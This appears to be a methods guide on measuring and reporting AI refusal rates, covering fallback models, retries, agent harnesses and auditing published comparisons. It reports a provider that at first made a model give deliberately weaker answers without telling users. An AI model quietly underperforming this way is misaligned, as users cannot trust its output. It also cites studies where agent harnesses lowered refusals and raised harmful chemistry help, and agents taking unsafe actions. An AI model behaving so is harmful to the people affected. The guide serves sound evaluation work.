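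Some safeguards may leave no refusal to count. Thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a blog review of the model's system card, reports that Anthropic at first limited Fable's help with developing advanced AI models without telling the user. An affected answer would have looked like a weak answer from Fable. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After the launch, it replaced the limit with a visible fallback, and it also records this change in the system card.

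### Three ways to score a refused task

Anthropic now supports fallback for seven models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, so evaluators will keep facing this choice. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) sets a good example by publishing scores with and without fallback answers for the benchmarks most affected. It also gives the number of tasks that used a fallback for two of them, which makes it possible to calculate a third score that leaves those tasks out:

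| Scoring rule | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Include fallback answers | 60 / 262 = 22.9% | 227 / 267 = 85.0% |
| Count tasks with a fallback as failures | 28 / 262 = 10.7% | 211 / 267 = 79.0% |
| Leave tasks with a fallback out | 28 / 67 = 41.8% | 211 / 244 = 86.5% |

On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 needed a fallback in 195 of the 262 tasks (74.4%). Its score on the same runs ranges from 10.7% to 41.8% depending on which of the three scoring rules is used. The refusal rate is 74.4% under all three, because it doesn't depend on what happened after the fallback.

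Including fallback answers makes sense for a buyer who will use the product with a fallback model. A fallback matters most in long tasks, where a refusal can waste a lot of work. In LatchBio's biology tests, Fable 5.1 often refused after it had started its analysis. In the median such run, it had already produced about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. LatchBio recommends a fallback to avoid losing that progress.

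The weakness of this rule is that the score partly measures the fallback model. On ProgramBench, a coding test, Fable's filters diverted every task, so a score with fallback would be the score of Opus 4.8. Thezvi puts that score at 79–88%, compared with 84–93% for Mythos 5. The choice of fallback can also distort comparisons between versions. Vals AI used Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Fable 5, but both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 for Fable 5.1, so some of any improvement on the affected tests could come from the newer fallback.

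Counting refusals as failures suits people who need the named model to do the work, or whose platform offers no fallback. It also shows most clearly where a model is unusable, as it is on GPQA Diamond. But it combines the model's mistakes with refusals triggered by the filter, so a low score doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

Excluding refused tasks comes closest to measuring what the model can do when it is allowed to try. But the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than the refused ones, so this selection can skew the score. The 41.8% on SRE Bench would be informative only when compared with other models' scores on the same 67 tasks, and even then it would not measure performance on the other 195.

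Leaving out a few tasks can change which model leads in a close comparison. Tessl, a company that sells software for coding agents, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks that both completed. Fable led by 92.9 points to 92.0. Tessl had excluded 26 tasks that Fable refused and Opus finished. Counting those tasks as zero for Fable would put Opus ahead overall if Opus averaged more than about 32 points on them. Tessl disclosed the exclusion, so readers can make this calculation.

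### Recording and reporting retries

The evaluator should log every attempt, including those the harness normally hides. Each entry needs the reason for the attempt, the model requested, the outcome and the model that answered. This invented extract covers two tasks:

| Task | Attempt | Reason | Model requested | Outcome | Model that answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 041 | 1 | First attempt | A | Provider block | – |
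| 041 | 2 | Fallback | B | Full answer | B |
| 042 | 1 | First attempt | A | Timeout | – |
| 042 | 2 | Network error | A | Model refusal | – |
| 042 | 3 | Identical resend | A | Full answer | A |

The first-attempt refusal rate for model A is 2 out of 2, because the timeout gave no verdict and attempt 2 counts in its place. One of the two tasks ends in a refusal with A alone, and neither does with the fallback. Reporting only the result with the fallback would make it look as if A had refused nothing.

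Reports should always give both the first-attempt rate and the end-of-task rate, with the retry limit, the stopping rule and any changes between attempts. If a fallback model was available, they should also name it and give the number of tasks it answered. Later rankings by Artificial Analysis include some of this information. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Fable 5 in those rankings as "with fallback", so readers know that a second model contributed. A fuller entry for the 100-prompt example would read: "Model A refused 80% of prompts on the first attempt and 72.5% after up to three identical attempts, with retries stopping at the first answer. With one attempt and fallback to model B, 72% were refused, and B answered 8 of the 100 prompts."

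## Comparing models across harnesses and checking a published rate

If an evaluator tests two models, each in its own maker's coding agent, the context, retry policy and reasoning effort may all differ along with the model. The gap between the two refusal rates could come from the models, the harnesses, or the way one model reacts to one harness, and the evaluator can't tell which from the two rates alone. To find out, the evaluator has to run at least some of the models in more than one harness.

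### One model in several harnesses

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first without a harness and then in each of five harnesses built for scientific work. The requests openly asked for ways to make compounds more dangerous. Each model got every request three times, and a keyword search counted the refusals:

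| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 94.0% | 89.3% | 46.0% |
| CACTUS | 82.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 58.0% |
| ChemToolAgent | 84.0% | 72.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% |
| Biomni | 78.0% | 83.3% | 74.7% | 57.3% |
| STELLA | 95.3% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 43.3% |
| DrugAgent | 18.7% | 39.3% | 25.3% | 8.7% |

GPT-5.2 refused most often without a harness but had the third-highest refusal rate in DrugAgent. GPT-6-Luna always refused least often, but the gap between its rate and GPT-5.6-Luna's ranged from 43 percentage points without a harness to 2 in ChemToolAgent. CACTUS, ChemToolAgent and Biomni raised GPT-6-Luna's refusal rate by 11 to 19 points but lowered the other three models' rates.

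Lee and colleagues also had model judges decide how often the responses gave harmful help. The comparison with DrugAgent is the most striking:

| Model | Refused, no harness | Refused, DrugAgent | Harmful help, no harness | Harmful help, DrugAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.7% | 18.7% | 1.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 39.3% | 3.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 89.3% | 25.3% | 6.0% | 14.7% |
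| GPT-6-Luna | 46.0% | 8.7% | 2.7% | 1.3% |

GPT-5.2 refused far less often and gave much more harmful help. GPT-6-Luna's refusal rate fell by 37 percentage points, but its harmful help didn't increase. About 90% of its responses in DrugAgent were neither detected refusals nor harmful answers. Many may have been incomplete or wrong, but Lee and colleagues say the totals don't show what these responses contained. A harness can therefore lower the refusal rate without making a model more useful to someone with bad intentions, so evaluators have to measure refusals and harmful help separately.

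The keyword search may also have missed some refusals among the remaining responses. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared keyword scoring with a model judge on 11,622 responses and found weak agreement (kappa 0.35). On one measure of DeepSeek's behaviour, keyword scoring gave a change of −14.2 points, while the judge gave +3.6. Models write differently in different harnesses, so a keyword search may miss more refusals in some than in others. This could exaggerate some of the drops that Lee and colleagues report, although the rise in harmful help from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 suggests that much of the change was real.

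Gringras ran six models on the same prompts through the API alone and in three simple harnesses. One harness adds a critic that reviews the model's first answer. It barely changed average over-refusal, which was 30.9% without a harness and 32.0% with the critic. Another splits each request into sub-questions, which the model answers separately before combining the results. This lowered GPT-5.2's over-refusal from 57.1% to 37.1%, but it also lowered Llama 4's refusal rate on unsafe prompts from 94.4% to 83.2%. One possible reason for both changes is that the model doesn't see the full request while answering each sub-question, although it does see it when splitting the request and when writing the final answer.

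An earlier study, *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), found a much more uniform effect. The researchers tested five models on four sets of prompts, in one agent with access to Wikipedia and two with web search. Four of the models were small open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the fifth was GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Without added safety instructions, the models refused less often with retrieval than without it in all 60 comparisons. On one set of harmful prompts, for instance, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 75% to 57% with web search. Harmful and biased answers also increased.

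Yu and colleagues conclude that access to outside material weakens refusals, and the drop is consistent enough to be good evidence of this for the models they tested. But adding retrieval also meant adding an agent framework, which can itself change the refusal rate. On one set of harmful prompts, Qwen2.5-3B refused 55% with web search in a framework called Agno and 82% with web search in another called AutoGen, while Llama 3.2 refused 88% in both. They also say that safety instructions failed to prevent the decline, but their results are more mixed. On another set of harmful prompts, these instructions raised Llama's refusal rate in AutoGen from 61% to 82%, the same as its rate without retrieval.

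The newer GPT-6-Luna refused more often in three of five harnesses, so the drop that Yu and colleagues found can't be used as a general correction for agents. *ClawsBench* (2026) points to further exceptions. It tested Claude models on 24 safety tasks in two harnesses, Claude Code and OpenClaw. In the fullest configuration, Opus 4.6 took unsafe actions in 23% of runs in both harnesses, and Sonnet 4.6 in 13%. In another configuration, Sonnet's rates were 21% in Claude Code and 9% in OpenClaw, but the confidence intervals overlap because there were so few tasks. These rates measure unsafe actions, so they don't show whether refusal rates were also similar across harnesses.

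### Three ways to arrange the test

| Design | What the evaluator runs | Claim it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared harness | Every model in the same harness | In this harness, A refuses more than B | The order may change in another harness |
| Own harnesses | Each model in its maker's harness | Product A refuses more than product B | It can't separate the model from the harness |
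| Crossed design | Every model in every harness | A refuses more than B across these harnesses, or the order depends on the harness | It costs more, and some models may need an adapter |

A shared harness is the usual choice for comparing models, and OpenAI's playbook recommends it. *Claw-Eval* (2026), an agent benchmark, uses the same code for every model, with no model-specific prompts or retry rules. It avoids product harnesses because they differ in retry policy and change between releases. A score from a product harness may be impossible to reproduce after the next update.

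*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) accepts a shared harness as a valid design but points out that the resulting ranking applies only to that harness. Some harnesses could also hide a difference between models. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, Claude models declined far more harmful tasks than other models when run without an agent framework. Inside such frameworks, agents attempted about 95% or more of the tasks, whichever model they used. The measure may explain some of this, because a task counted as attempted if the agent attempted it in any of three runs. A model that refused 60% of runs at random would still be counted as attempting 78% of tasks.

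A plain shared harness can also skew a comparison. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) ran four models on chains of coding tasks in a minimal harness called mini-swe-agent and in three others. In five of the 12 comparisons, the model did clearly worse in the other harness than in the minimal one, and in none did it do clearly better. Testing only in the minimal harness would have overestimated how well some models work in the others. For refusals, the simplest safeguard is to repeat the comparison in a second shared harness and check whether the models rank in the same order.

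*Testing each model in its own harness* suits a buyer who is choosing between finished products, and it avoids running a model in software that works poorly with it. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. In all 20 repetitions of the analysis, choosing a harness separately for each model gave better scores on unseen tasks than choosing one harness for all the models.

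But a model doesn't necessarily perform best in its maker's own harness. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 80 coding tasks, each in its maker's harness and in a neutral one. Opus solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in the neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in the neutral one. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. However, Anthropic's harness was 9 points worse than the neutral one on repository tasks and 24 points better on contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this split only after seeing the data, so it needs a new test.

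*The crossed design* gives the most information. With four models, three harnesses, 100 prompts and five attempts per prompt, it takes 6,000 attempts, compared with 2,000 for a single shared harness. It shows whether the models rank differently in different harnesses, which neither of the smaller designs can do. With many combinations, the evaluator can estimate how much of the variation in the results comes from the model, the harness, their interaction and repeated runs, as *MedicalHarness* (2026) does for medical tasks.

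The repeated runs are essential for separating harness effects from random variation. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard coding tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, and so did rerunning the same harness. The paper also found some real effects, but their direction depended on the model. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with one model and 14 points above one of them with another.

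It isn't always possible to run every model in every harness, and a combination that runs may still not be a fair test. Liu and Han could run other companies' models in Claude Code only through a compatibility layer that translates the requests. If a model refused more often there, the translation could be the cause. The evaluator should check a few logs to confirm that the system prompt, tools and effort setting reached the model as intended.

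Researchers disagree about how much harnesses matter. Zhang and colleagues argue that, on long tasks, the harness often affects scores more than the choice between leading models. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a coding benchmark in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in the standard harness. Liu and Han reply that most such comparisons rest on single runs, and that some harnesses were better adapted to the benchmark than others. Their own repeated runs make this more cautious view more convincing for coding scores. The chemistry results show much larger effects on refusals, so it is still worth checking whether the harness changes refusal rates, even if it has little effect on coding scores.

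### A two-by-two example

Suppose an evaluator gives two models the same 100 legitimate prompts, first in each maker's own harness and then in a shared one:

| | Own harness | Shared harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 28% | −12 points |
| Model B | 22% | 26% | +4 points |
| Gap between A and B | 18 points | 2 points | −16 points |

A refuses almost twice as often as B in the makers' harnesses, but the two are nearly level in the shared one. The move lowers A's rate and raises B's. This difference in how the models respond is an interaction, and its size is

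interaction = [*R*(A, own) − *R*(A, shared)] − [*R*(B, own) − *R*(B, shared)] = 12 − (−4) = 16 points

Averaging the two columns would hide it. A would average 34% and B 24%, a gap of 10 points that appears in neither setting.

The evaluator may conclude that product A refuses these prompts more often than product B, and that most of the 18-point gap disappears in the shared harness. It would be wrong to conclude that A's harness makes every model refuse more, because B has never run in it. "Own harness" refers to two different programs, so a full crossed design would have six combinations, and two are missing. At least two explanations fit the four known results:

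| | A's harness | B's harness | Shared harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If each harness affects both models equally** | | | |
| Model A | 40% | 24% | 28% |
| Model B | 38% | 22% | 26% |
| **If each maker's harness affects only its own model** | | | |
| Model A | 40% | 28% | 28% |
| Model B | 26% | 22% | 26% |

In the first case, A refuses 2 points more than B in every harness, so nearly all of the original gap comes from the harnesses. In the second, the gap is 14 points in A's harness and 6 in B's, so each maker's harness affects its own model differently from the other model. Running the two missing combinations would show which case is closer to the truth. Until then, the 16 points measure only an interaction between the models and the choice of own or shared harness.

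The sample also limits the conclusion. With one attempt per prompt, and if the results for a prompt were unrelated across the four combinations, the 95% intervals would be:

| Quantity | 100 prompts | 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in own harnesses (18 points) | 5 to 31 | 12 to 24 |
| Gap in shared harness (2 points) | −10 to 14 | −4 to 8 |
| Interaction (16 points) | −2 to 34 | 7 to 25 |

With 100 prompts, the evaluator can distinguish the gap between the models from zero when each runs in its own harness, but not when both run in the shared one. The interval for the interaction, which is the difference between these two gaps, includes zero, so the test is too small to establish that the harness matters. Analysing the four results prompt by prompt would usually narrow these intervals.

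A 2-point gap also doesn't prove that the models refuse equally often. To support that claim, the evaluator has to choose a margin in advance and show that the whole interval lies inside it. Gringras used a margin of 2 points and a 90% interval. Even with a looser margin of 5 points, the evaluator in this example would need nearly 1,200 prompts for an observed gap of 2 points to pass, unless pairing reduced the variation.

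### Changing one factor at a time

Once the evaluator knows that A refuses less in the shared harness, the next step is to find out why. The evaluator starts with A in its own harness, replaces one setting with the shared harness's version, runs the same prompts, and restores the original setting before changing the next one.

Suppose that A's own harness never retries. In it, A always refuses 26 of the 100 prompts and refuses another 28 half the time. The shared harness resends each refused prompt once in a clean context. It also has a shorter system prompt, with which A always refuses 23 prompts and refuses another 20 half the time. The two harnesses use different effort levels, but this makes no difference to A's refusals:

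| Version of A's harness | Calculation | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 26 + 28 × ½ | 40% |
| Shared harness's effort level | 26 + 28 × ½ | 40% |
| Shared harness's context | 23 + 20 × ½ | 33% |
| Shared harness's retry policy | 26 + 28 × ¼ | 33% |
| All three | 23 + 20 × ¼ | 28% |

The context and the retry policy each lower the rate by 7 points alone, but together they lower it by only 12. The shorter system prompt leaves fewer uncertain prompts on which a retry can turn a refusal into an answer, so the retry then removes only 5 points. Starting from the shared harness and reversing either change alone also gives a difference of 5 points. The evaluator can report that each factor accounts for 5 to 7 points, depending on which changes first. Assigning an exact share to each would suggest more precision than the experiment allows.

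If the last row had come out at 34% instead of 28%, some other difference between the harnesses would still be unexplained. The output limit would be worth checking, since Liu and Han link OpenCode's 8-to-9-point deficit to responses that hit the limit, which OpenCode did not continue. Tool descriptions, extra messages and the handling of blocked turns are other possible causes. If the context turns out to matter, the evaluator can test the system prompt, tools and history separately.

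The evaluator can calculate the effect of identical retries in a clean context from repeated attempts, as described earlier, without new runs. Measuring the effects of effort and context requires new runs, preferably interleaved with runs of the unchanged harness.

It is hard to keep each change to a harness small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) kept the model and tasks fixed and changed only how one harness managed a long session. The agent fully solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43. This is strong evidence that the harness can matter when space for context is tight. But the new version both shortened older tool results and responded to repeated or stalled work, so we can't tell from the experiment which change helped.

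Gringras separated the effect of the instructions from the effect of the number of calls more cleanly. Several versions of a harness made the same four calls to the model but gave it different instructions for reviewing its answers. On a test of social bias, the version with minimal instructions changed accuracy by less than 4 points for all six models. The version with the most forceful instructions lowered accuracy for every model, by 2 to 22 points. Because the number of calls was the same, the instructions must have caused the difference. The same approach would work for refusals.

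Some harnesses have parts that are harder to remove individually. STELLA, one of the chemistry harnesses, uses its code interpreter both to run calculations and to produce the final response, so removing the interpreter would break the agent. Lee and colleagues say they don't yet know which parts of the harnesses changed the refusal rates. When removing one part forces changes to others, the evaluator should describe the result as a comparison of two configurations and list every difference between them.

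### A record to publish with the rate

Readers can judge a refusal rate only if they know how the evaluator produced it. The following record covers the inputs that can change the number:

| Field | What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Requests, attempts or tasks | A low rate per request can become a high rate per task |
| Prompts | Source, number, topics, and whether the system should refuse them | A refusal can be a success or a mistake |
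| Model | Exact name, version returned by the provider, and test dates | The model behind a name can change |
| Safeguards | Provider, account permissions, and filters on or off | Blocks may outnumber the model's own refusals |
| Harness | Name, version, system prompt and tools | Any of these can change what the model accepts |
| Context | Starting history, resets and compaction | One earlier block or refusal can affect later requests |
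| Reasoning | Effort setting and output limit | Defaults differ, and a low limit can cut off answers |
| Repeats | Attempts per prompt and the order of runs | They determine how much chance affects the rate |
| Retries and fallback | Limit, stopping rule, changes made and any second model | They can remove refusals from the final result |
| Judge | Rule or model, version, label definitions and error checks | A different judge can give a different rate |
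| Counts | Every label, including missing and truncated runs | Readers can then recalculate the rate |
| Uncertainty | Interval and method of grouping related prompts | A gap may be no larger than chance would produce |

Software can fill in much of this record. Arjmandi's system stored a code derived from the full configuration with every run, so changing a setting would change the code. It also checked which model the provider was serving before each phase. That check once used a different route to the model than the study did, and Arjmandi had to correct it. An identity check is useful only if it uses the same provider and settings as the test.

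The record should name the version of the scoring code as well as the judge. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a survey of the software that researchers use to run tests, describes a widely used program with the positions of certain answers written into its code. When the dataset had a different layout, the program silently mislabelled results. Only 22.8% of the programs it surveyed can estimate uncertainty, so evaluators will often have to calculate the interval themselves.

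A comparison needs a record for each model, with any differences marked. If the system prompt is confidential, the evaluator can publish its length, purpose and version number, and let an independent reviewer read the prompt. This is less useful than publishing the full text, but readers can still tell whether two tests used the same prompt.

### Auditing "A refuses twice as often as B"

Suppose a company publishes this claim: "Model A refuses twice as often as model B. In June, we gave each model the same 100 legitimate security tasks in its maker's coding agent. A refused 40 and B refused 20."

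The company states the unit, the number of tasks, the month and the harnesses. It also says that the tasks are the same and legitimate, so a refusal counts as a mistake. But the test compared two coding agents, so even with every missing detail filled in, the results couldn't support the headline's claim that model A refuses twice as often as model B. They could support a claim about the agents if the other omissions turn out to be harmless.

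A reader can sort the omissions by whether there is a reasonable limit on how much each could change the result. If A still refuses more at both ends of that range, the omission only adds uncertainty. If the omission could remove or reverse the gap, nobody should use the comparison until the company supplies the detail.

Four omissions are serious enough to make this comparison unusable:

- **Provider blocks.** The company doesn't say whether it counted them. If B's provider returned 20 blocks as errors and the script ignored them, B really refused 40 tasks, the same as A.
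- **Retries and fallback.** If only B's agent resends refused requests or passes them to another model, the 20 refusals are what remained after the software had hidden the rest.
- **Resets.** If A's 100 tasks shared one session, and a block on the 61st stayed in the context, that one block could have caused all 40 refusals.
- **The judge.** A list of phrases that matches A's usual refusals but misses B's could create the whole gap. Using the same list for both wouldn't solve this.

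Other omissions matter less. The company gives no confidence interval, but a reader can estimate one from the counts. If the tasks are unrelated and each model attempted them once, the 95% interval for the 20-point difference is about 8 to 32 points, and the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.2. "Twice" is therefore too precise, although A refuses more across the whole range.

A few missing runs would also widen the range. If each product lost five runs and the company counted them as non-refusals, A's true number of refusals could be 40 to 45 and B's 20 to 25. The ratio would then be between 1.6 and 2.25, before allowing for chance. If the company can't say how many runs are missing, the ratio can't be limited this way, and the omission is one of the serious ones.

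How much the missing effort setting matters depends on how the company chose it. If both agents ran at customers' default settings, omitting the exact level makes the test harder to repeat but doesn't undermine a claim about the products. If the company raised the effort for only one agent, the comparison no longer describes what customers would see. The missing version numbers are a similar case, because the month narrows down the versions, but the exact dates matter more if A's tests ran before an update and B's after it.

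If the company checked its logs and found no hidden blocks, retries, fallbacks or carried-over refusals, and a person confirmed the labels, it could publish a narrower claim: "In June, A's coding agent refused 40 of 100 legitimate security tasks and B's refused 20, counting model refusals and provider blocks. Each task ran once in a fresh session at default effort, with no retries or fallback. The difference was 20 points, with a 95% interval of 8 to 32." To make a claim about the models themselves, the company would have to run both in at least one shared harness.
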